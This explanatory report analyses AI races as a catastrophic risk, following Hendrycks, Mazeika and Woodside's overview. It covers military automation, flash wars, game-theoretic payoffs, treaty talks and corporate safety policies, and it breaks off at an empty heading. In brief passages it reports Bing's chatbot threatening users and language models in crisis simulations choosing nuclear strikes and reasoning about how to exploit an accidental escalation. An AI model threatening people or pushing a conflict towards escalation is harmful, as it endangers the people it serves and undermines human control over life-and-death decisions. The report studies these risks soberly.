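# The AI Race as a Catastrophic Risk: The Argument of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside

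## What the 2023 paper says about AI races

An AI race is competition between states or companies that pushes them to build and deploy artificial intelligence less safely than they would all prefer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (hereafter the Overview), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives one of the fuller accounts of how such a race could end in disaster. The three wrote it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and published it in June 2023.

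Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside usually write for machine-learning researchers, but they wrote the Overview for a general audience. A footnote on its first page gives this as the reason for its stories, imagery and simplified style. The Overview takes its method from risk management, asking "what could go wrong?" before anything has. Each main chapter describes a group of hazards, illustrates them with a short piece of fiction, proposes remedies and ends with a sketch of a world that has handled the problem well. The Overview concedes that some of its scenarios are likelier than others and that some rule each other out. It focuses mainly on existential catastrophes, meaning events from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

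### Four sources of risk

The Overview sorts the dangers by source and labels each source by its kind of cause. The authors cite a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these labels.

| Source of risk | What it covers | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to do large-scale harm, for instance to design a pathogen | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition drives states and companies to deploy unsafe AI, although this is in no one's interest | Environmental or structural |
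| Organizational risks | Accidents arise from the complexity of AI and of the organizations that build it | Accidental |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves | Internal |

The race is a structural cause because it can end badly even if everyone involved is decent, competent and well informed. Each party is responding sensibly to what its rivals do or might do. In the Overview's story about automated warfare, military leaders know that a malfunction could start a war by accident. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. The companies in the chapter are in a similar position, because a developer that goes slowly gives an advantage to one that does not.

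### Collective action problems

Economists and political scientists call this kind of trap a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines it as a situation in which all the parties would be better off if they could all cooperate, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of paying in a shop. Customers as a group do best if everyone pays, since otherwise the shop closes, but any single customer does better still by taking the goods without paying while the others pay. A law against theft solves this problem. Rival AI developers often have no comparable law to restrain them, and no police force has authority over states.

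Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with carbon emissions and leave its logic informal, but it is easy to spell out. Take two companies that must each choose between testing a new model thoroughly and releasing it early. Suppose each ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. It releases early while its rival tests.
2. Both test.
3. Both release early.
4. It tests while its rival releases early.

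Early release is then the better choice whatever the rival does. So both release early and get their third-best outcome, though each would have got its second-best if neither had released early. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

What it would take for companies to cooperate depends on how they rank the outcomes. If a company believed that any early release would probably kill everybody, including its own staff, it would no longer most prefer to release early while its rival tests. It would willingly test for as long as it trusted the rival to do the same, so distrust would be the only obstacle, and good inspections might remove it. The Overview draws on both this case and the prisoner's dilemma without separating them. It says that individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. Shortly afterwards it argues that no one gains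 from a ruinous race, which makes it rational for every party to work towards cooperation. That is true if distrust is the only obstacle, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is true only of steps that change the incentives, such as a treaty with penalties.

Not every collective action problem is bad for the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a price war, which all the sellers would like to stop but which benefits their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to keep such competition going. A race to the bottom on safety is different because it leaves AI systems less safe than either society or the companies themselves would want. If the companies are content with the level of safety and only the public loses, trust between them will not help, and somebody has to make them pay for the harm.

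*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the subject more finely than the 2023 paper. It separates race dynamics, in which competition directly undermines safety, from collective action problems, in which everyone agrees that a safety measure would be good but nobody adopts it. One reason is free-riding. Another is that a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards unless an outside party can enforce the promise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that the papers on race incentives, only about one in seven of those reviewed, largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They differ mainly over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

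### The nuclear arms race as a model

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate a race. Neither superpower wanted the situation it was in, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival, wanted at least parity, and built more weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The Overview's introduction recounts that during the crisis, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard that submarine and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons more through luck than wisdom.

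The comparison shows that two governments can knowingly build something that both would rather did not exist. It is weaker as a forecast, since the nuclear race did not end in nuclear war, and deterrence may deserve more of the credit for that than the authors give it. AI also looks worse in one respect. An AI system starts to make money when its owner puts it to work, so the pressure to use it is there from the first day, whereas no one gains from firing a warhead to keep up with a competitor.

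### The claim that races are the likeliest cause of catastrophe

The chapter's discussion of companies ends with its boldest claim, that an existential catastrophe would most likely result from people's failure to end AI races together. The authors present this as their view, without attaching a probability to it or comparing the race with malicious use, accidents or rogue AI. Just before this, they say only that militaries and companies face incentives at odds with what would make everyone better off. That is a reason to think races are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than, say, an engineered pandemic. The Overview's method is little help with that comparison, because it lists things that could go wrong without weighting them.

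One can build a better argument for the ranking from a later chapter, on how the four sources of risk interact. In its main example, a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent uses it to do harm. The race has raised an organizational risk, which has in turn made malicious use more likely.

Two more examples lead to a loss of control. In one, a research team under competitive pressure and with poor safety habits mistakes a general gain in capability for a gain in safety. More capable models then arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and further intensifies the competition. In the other, military rivalry makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so any loss of control kills more people. The chapter on rogue AIs adds that competition is one reason companies would find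 it attractive to deploy systems they control only imperfectly.

These are thought experiments, and individual steps in them can be wrong. For example, competition could raise spending on security as well as lower it, because a company that is ahead has a strong motive to keep its models out of its rivals' hands. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the thought experiment does not settle.

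It is also unclear which catastrophes should be attributed to the race. Suppose the leaked model helps someone to release a deadly pathogen. The race, the poor security and the murderer could each be called the cause. The Overview's conclusion calls its four categories "proximate causes", meaning those closest to the event, which would put this catastrophe under malicious use. The race comes first only if one counts the conditions further back. Counting them may well be more useful, since easing a race would weaken several causal chains at once. But the claim then becomes one about where intervention would do most good, and to judge it one would still want to know how many catastrophes would happen without a race. The Overview implies that there would probably be some. Its chapter on organizations opens with the Challenger shuttle and Chernobyl, both chosen to show that disasters happen even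 when competitive pressure is low.

The ranking is best read as an informed judgement. The argument supports the more modest claim that a race plausibly contributes to every other risk on the list.

### Replies to objections

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues answer twelve frequently asked questions, and about half of the answers touch on races. In the most direct one, they respond to the worry that AI development is unstoppable, or that stopping it would take an invasive global surveillance regime. They argue that advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium, and that the rising cost of frontier systems leaves only a few actors able to build them. Governments could therefore monitor chips, with little need to monitor people. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that this is feasible but say little about whether states would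 be willing to do it. Willingness is the harder half of a collective action problem, since each state must agree to the tracking and believe that the others have. The argument also applies better to the training of new models than to the spread of existing ones, which, as the authors note elsewhere, anyone can duplicate by copying a file.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside answer people who think the benefits of AI justify the risk by pointing out that extinction, unlike delay, is permanent. They want developers to proceed slowly until the existential risk is negligible, and suggest a threshold of below 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, per century. They apply the same reasoning to enthusiasts who say that humanity loses a galaxy it might have settled with each year of delay, since extinction would mean losing all of them.

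Several shorter replies have competition in the background:

- **Shutting AI down.** People might switch off a particular system, but AI development as a whole has no off-switch. The authors propose that the major powers build a shared one.
- **Built-in rules.** Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would do nothing about competitive pressure, even if a machine could follow them.
- **Power-seeking.** AI need not want power to end up with it, because competition leads people to hand it over through automation.
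- **Human-machine teams.** Such teams may not keep people relevant for long. In chess they once beat computers playing alone, and they arguably no longer have any advantage.

The twelve objections do not include the familiar one that a country or company which slows down merely gives the lead to a less careful rival. The Overview comes closest to a reply in the chapter's proposals, where it says that international coordination would let nations keep high standards with less fear of being undercut. Whether coordination is enough depends on verification and enforcement, and the Overview calls for both without describing how either would work.

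### The three cases, and the textbook

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make a military, a corporate and an evolutionary argument about AI races. In the military argument, states hand weapons and decisions to AI for fear of falling behind, which raises the danger of a "flash war" too fast for people to stop and tempts leaders to risk extinction to avoid defeat. In the corporate argument, companies release products too early, as some manufacturers did before well-known industrial disasters, and replace workers with AI until people lose the skill to run their own affairs. The evolutionary argument describes both races as natural selection among AI systems, in which the systems that spread most widely are not necessarily those that serve people best. The paper proposes six remedies: safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence,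 international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI. Regulation, coordination and public control most directly address the incentives to race.

Hendrycks reprints most of the Overview as the opening chapter of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which appeared online in 2024 and in print the next year. The section on races is almost unchanged. It repeats the claim about the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, again without a supporting estimate. The list of remedies is gone, although a promise of one remains in the section's introduction, and the book covers policy in a separate chapter on governance. For a deeper treatment of races, Hendrycks refers readers to the chapter "Collective Action Problems", which covers the prisoner's dilemma, theories of bargaining and conflict, and evolutionary pressures. In the summer of 2024, the Center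 for AI Safety first ran its free online course on the book, with nine weeks of small-group discussion.

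## The military race and automated warfare

The military argument is about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it both to autonomous weapons, which can identify, target and kill without human intervention, and to the command systems behind them. They do not regard such weapons as a catastrophe in themselves. What worries them is a sequence of steps that the weapons could set off:

1. AI takes in more battlefield information than people can and acts on it faster, so combat speeds up.
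2. People can no longer make well-informed decisions in the time available.
3. Commanders therefore delegate more decisions to machines, including decisions to return fire.
4. Rivals follow for fear of defeat, and combat speeds up again.
5. One system detects an attack that is not happening and retaliates. The other side's systems retaliate in turn.

A single malfunction could start a flash war, too fast for people to stop. If one state's automated weapons attacked because of a malfunction, the second state's machines would be responding to a real attack, and might be working exactly as designed.

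Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely even when they work as intended. A government that attacks with machines risks few of its own soldiers, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to weaken opposition to war at home. Unfamiliar weapons also make it hard to judge who would win, so a state may attack because it wrongly believes it is ahead. The argument about soldiers' lives has limits, because an enemy can still bomb the cities of a country that sends no troops abroad.

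### How good the evidence is

In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. This supports the claim about speed, at least for a contest with one opponent, clear rules and no civilians.

The evidence from Libya is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues write that fully autonomous drones were "likely" first used in battle there, in March 2020, when a drone without human oversight hunted down retreating forces. Their source, a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts, is less definite. In a passage that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" attacked convoys and retreating troops, without specifying which. As an example, the panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives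 into its target. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

But an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and the article reprinted by the ICRC notes that the panel never explicitly said an autonomous attack had killed anyone. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, more accurately calls the episode a "possible use". According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, though it had an obvious interest in denying this. Even in November 2026, activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described only select instances of drones striking independently, not a widespread rollout.

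The main example of automated retaliation is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. It would detect a cyberattack on American infrastructure, block it and launch a counterattack with no human involved. So at least one major power has been willing to consider automatic retaliation. This is weak evidence that states would do the same with weapons that kill people, because a mistaken counterattack would do far more harm.

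On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues think a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if he had. That is hard to know, because his superiors might also have doubted the report. Still, Petrov could question whether the report made sense, while a machine programmed to retaliate on a signal from the sensors would have done so without that check.

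The idea of a flash war is modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. An exchange helped steady prices by automatically pausing trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the market soon recovered. Traders had to accept the pause because they were all customers of the exchange. Two countries at war have no such institution above them, so in this respect a flash war would be harder to stop than a crash.

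A flash war would also be harder to start. States would have to let machines launch serious attacks, and they have good reasons not to do this with nuclear weapons. A country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate long after a surprise attack, so it gains little by retaliating within seconds. In the Overview's story, a new technology removes this obstacle by making surprise attacks swift and decisive. Without such a technology, automation seems more likely to spread in air defence, drone combat and cyber operations, where seconds matter. A flash war would then probably begin as a conventional clash, and people might have time to stop it before it turned nuclear.

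Cyberattacks could also lead to war. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make such attacks more frequent, more destructive and harder to trace. A state that cannot tell who attacked it may hit back at the wrong country, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less to fear from retaliation. Attackers might also hijack an enemy's AI weapons. The authors leave open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and their argument depends heavily on the answer.

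### A 10 percent risk against a 99 percent risk

Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders might take these risks even if they understood them. Suppose military leaders see a 10 percent chance that more autonomous weapons would end in a loss of control over superhuman AI, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. People at war often feel that they are fighting for survival. The authors conclude that rational leaders may therefore accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

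The numbers are invented, and the argument moves rather quickly from losing control to extinction. It also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each side's best choice may depend on what the other does. This report's own illustration, which follows, lets both sides choose.

Two evenly matched states are at war. Each one that automates its forces creates an independent 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs both states E. Losing the war costs the loser L. If there is no catastrophe, a state that automates alone loses 1 percent of the time, and states that make the same choice each lose half the time. The expected cost to a state is then:

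| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0.5L | 0.10E + 0.891L |
| **State automates** | 0.10E + 0.009L | 0.19E + 0.405L |

When both automate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent, and each state loses the war in half of the remaining 81 percent of cases. Against a rival that restrains, automating pays if 0.10E + 0.009L is less than 0.5L, which means that E must be less than about 4.9 times L. Against a rival that automates, the same comparison gives a threshold of 5.4. What the two states should do therefore depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than defeat:

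| E divided by L | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Automate, and both are better off than if both had restrained |
| 0.5 to 4.9 | Automate whatever the rival does, though both would gain from joint restraint |
| 4.9 to 5.4 | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above 5.4 | Restrain whatever the rival does |

Between 0.5 and 4.9, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the narrow range above 4.9, distrust is the only obstacle to restraint.

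A ratio above 5.4 is easy to defend for a country's citizens, because most nations that lost wars in the past century still exist, while extinction would kill everyone. A leader who expects defeat to end in prison or execution may see little difference between defeat and extinction. Leaders may also put the chance of a catastrophe far below 10 percent. At 1 percent per state, automating remains the better choice until E is about 49 times L.

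The calculation assumes that the war has already begun. If the chance of war is only one in ten, and automated forces are as dangerous in peacetime as in war, all the thresholds fall to a tenth of their values. That gives a government that expects peace much less reason to risk automating its forces.

### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that the AI race is not a classic arms race, in which one side can get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a losing move even for an entirely selfish person. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might do so anyway and would be less careful, but everyone may fall in as a result.

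In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace adds that people can race without a good reason. She compares this to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. She objects to using the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others or giving up on coordination.

If E is more than 5.4 times L, Grace is right in this illustration that racing is a mistake, because a state should hold back even when its rival does not. If E is less than 4.9 times L, states do have an incentive to race, but she is still right that both sides gain from an agreement as long as E is more than 0.5 times L. Her 2023 essay lists several factors that could change the game, including how bad it is to come second (roughly L) and how much the danger rises when others speed up (roughly the 10 percent). So her disagreement with people who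 speak of an arms race is mostly about how large such quantities are, which can't be settled by calling the situation a race.

Her case is stronger for superhuman AI than for the weapons that armies are buying now. In Grace's 2022 survey, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The risk from a single new drone programme is surely far smaller. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe automation that proceeds in small steps. Each step can look worth its risk, and the total risk can still reach a level that no government would have chosen at the outset.

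### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what AI models do when they play national leaders or advise them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and, at the same time, privately chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had made the move.

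Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated a lesser step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

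Some of this aggression may come from the set-up, because players in some scenarios were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne also compares the models with history and strategic theory, not with people playing the same game. The findings on accidental escalation are perhaps the most relevant to a flash war. Opponents could not know that an escalation was unintended, and the player responsible sometimes reasoned about how to exploit the mistake.

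A much larger test gave lower figures. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation. They varied the country the model was advising, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Gemini chose a strike most often, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and a single use of nuclear weapons was enough for a game to count.

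Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, so a commander who asked twice could easily get different advice. Three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and as Payne notes, no one proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to the advice that officers might receive under pressure.

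### Rules on weapons and nuclear launch

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, ABC News reported. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), whatever they propose could be optional. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

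Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three on the last night, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and the headline reflects that. But ABC News reports the same outcome and says Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. An agreement that left out the leading military powers would do little to slow a race between them.

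States have gone further on nuclear launch, at least in words. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all of them had boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

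These statements cover the decision to launch but don't specify how much of the warning system machines may run. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command. Petrov's false alarm arose in the warning system. Requiring a human to approve a launch is a real safeguard only if that person has the time and independent information to doubt the machines' output.

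In the United States, a dispute over who may set limits on military AI has reached the courts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

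A government's refusal to accept restrictions doesn't prove that it plans to build autonomous weapons with Claude. But the case suggests that one supplier can do little to slow a military race, since a government that dislikes the supplier's terms can penalise it and buy from a competitor.

### Remedies between states

The remedies Hendrycks and colleagues propose that apply most directly to military rivalry are human oversight, cyberdefence and international coordination. They stress that a human should always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Public control of AI could also be international, with nations developing advanced AI in a joint project, much as they collaborate on particle physics at CERN.

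Human oversight and better cyberdefence should make accidents rarer, but this can also make automation more tempting. Suppose E is twenty times L in the illustration. At a 10 percent risk per state, both states hold back from automating and there is no catastrophe. At 1 percent, both automate, and the combined risk is about 2 percent. Safer systems are still worth having because states may automate anyway, but they are no substitute for an agreement.

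An agreement depends on verification. If E is twice L, each state expects to lose 0.5L under joint restraint, but a state that secretly automates alone reduces its expected loss to about 0.21L. If its rival noticed at once and followed, both would expect to lose about 0.79L, and cheating would leave the first state worse off. But cheating is hard to notice with autonomous weapons. An inspector can count drones like the Kargu-2, but the same drone can fly under manual control or steer itself, and software may be the only difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one. A joint project avoids some of this problem by leaving fewer rivals to inspect, but it would require the great powers to share the technology they most want to keep from one another.

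Hendrycks later turned to deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he argues that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Rivals could sabotage such a project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the threat can deter a bid for dominance. Deterrence requires less trust than a treaty because each state relies on its own ability to do damage.

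The main objection is that states may not know when to strike. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state following this strategy would have to act beforehand, based on a guess about how close a secret project was to success. Petrov's alarm proved false when no missiles arrived, but a government might never learn that a report of an AI breakthrough was mistaken. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over a harmless data centre, and one that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its project or speed it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build large data centres away from cities. Those measures could limit the damage from a strike, but governments would still have to guess how far their rivals had progressed.

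## The corporate race and the erosion of safety

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies into risks they would rather avoid, even though going bankrupt is a milder fate than losing a war. Rigorous testing takes time, so a careful developer releases its models later than a careless one. Customers buy the best product available today, and money and talented staff tend to follow them. The careful developer can then cut corners to catch up, or keep its standards and lose influence over how the industry builds AI. In both cases, most people end up using models from less careful developers.

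Competition erodes a precaution only if the precaution costs a company more than its customers will pay for it. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so competition gives the developer a reason to fix it. But few customers would pay extra for thorough checks on whether a model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition is therefore likely to erode precautions against rare harms to people who aren't customers first, and those precautions matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

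### Microsoft's launch of Bing

The Overview's main example from the AI industry is Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" and promised to move fast. Within weeks, Bing's chatbot had threatened to harm users. In an internal email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later".

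This is unusually direct evidence of motive, since the executives gave the race as their reason for hurrying. The evidence of harm is weak, because the chatbot had no means of carrying out its threats and Microsoft soon curbed them by limiting the length of conversations. Schillace's advice is reasonable for faults that a company can fix later, but a company in a hurry may not find out in time which faults those are.

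### Three industrial disasters

Hendrycks and colleagues take their examples of serious harm from older industries. Their first case is the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970 with its fuel tank near the rear bumper. In their account, Ford knew from tests that the tank often exploded in a crash, calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car, and decided this was too expensive. They quote Ford's president at the time as saying that "safety doesn't sell."

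The story that Ford coldly priced its own customers' deaths at $11 a car is mostly a legend. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the $11 figure comes from a memo Ford wrote for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered American cars and light trucks in general and did not deal with rear-end collisions. It dates from 1973, so it cannot explain Ford's earlier decision to launch the Pinto. Schwartz does not clear Ford, which knew that the tank was vulnerable and passed up fairly cheap improvements. Ford was also competing with inexpensive imports, which probably made small savings matter more.

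The Boeing 737 Max is the best of the three examples because the competitor and the deadline are easy to identify, and the pressure affected the testing and training that failed. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft, and it added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to adjust how the plane handled. One of Boeing's selling points was that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining. Inadequate testing and pilot training contributed to two crashes within months of each other that killed 346 people.

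In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. The company had cut spending on maintenance and staff training as profits fell. Falling profits are a different problem from a race to be first, and a monopoly that was losing money might have made the same cuts. But Bhopal is the closest of the three cases to an AI catastrophe in one respect. Most of the victims were neighbours of the plant who had never bought anything from it, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer supplier.

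Hendrycks and colleagues picked these cases because something went wrong in them. The cases show that competition can contribute to a disaster, but not that disasters are more common where competition is stronger. Finding that out would require looking at how whole industries have developed.

### When competition makes products safer

Aviation, the industry that produced the 737 Max, also provides the best evidence against the claim that competition erodes safety. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer over decades of competition. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. An airline that neglects safety can lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the settlements contributed to the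 airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and national and international regulation.

Their second example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Early critics had predicted that rival providers would rush to build cheap reactors and lower safety standards. The example is weaker evidence about competition, because many reactors belong to state-owned companies or to utilities with protected markets. It better supports the claim that strict regulation works, though some analysts think the rules are now so strict that they hold the industry back.

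Hendrycks does not dispute this record and, as Boudry and Friederich note, accepts that technologies can become safer in a competitive market. The Overview also uses aviation to argue for regulation. It cites the saying that aviation rules are "written in blood" and urges regulators to act on AI before a catastrophe. The two sides therefore disagree about whether buyers, regulators and courts can reward safety in AI as they have in aviation.

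Boudry and Friederich give two reasons for doubt:

- **Breadth of use.** Reactor safety rules can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, and engineers can trace how each might come about. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, some of which no regulator has thought of.
- **Opacity.** Engineers understand why a reactor or an aeroplane behaves as it does. AI developers often cannot explain or predict what their models do.

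Boudry and Friederich add that opacity is not new. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and their potatoes sometimes turned poisonous. They conclude that breadth and opacity make AI harder to regulate but do not by themselves favour selfish systems, a claim that belongs to a separate argument about evolution. The comparison with potatoes is only partly reassuring, because a poisonous potato harms only the few people who eat it. Aviation became safe because people learned from many accidents, each small on the scale of a civilisation. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, and no court could award damages after one.

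Competition for staff may reward safety even where competition for customers does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who were drawn by one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's approach draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this is not worth it if even the best current practices are inadequate.

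### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The Overview is much more pessimistic than Amodei. It says that many employees of AI companies care about safety, but that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which also came to see commercialisation as necessary. This history shows how the need for capital can reshape a company, but not how much safety work either company gave up.

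Their written safety policies are a more direct test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that pausing careful developers while others continued could make the world less safe. OpenAI began rewriting its whole safety rulebook in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

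A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses invented numbers to explain the reasoning behind such policies. Suppose a company thinks that rapid development has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in anyone else's. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, because the others would carry on. The logic is sound, but every company can apply it to itself, and none will stop if they all act on it, even though at most one of them can be right to think that it is the safest.

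Many employees of frontier AI companies seem to see their position this way. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation. The statement supports the Overview's account of the incentives, though it also shows that employees still care about safety despite the competition.

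### The pauses of 2026

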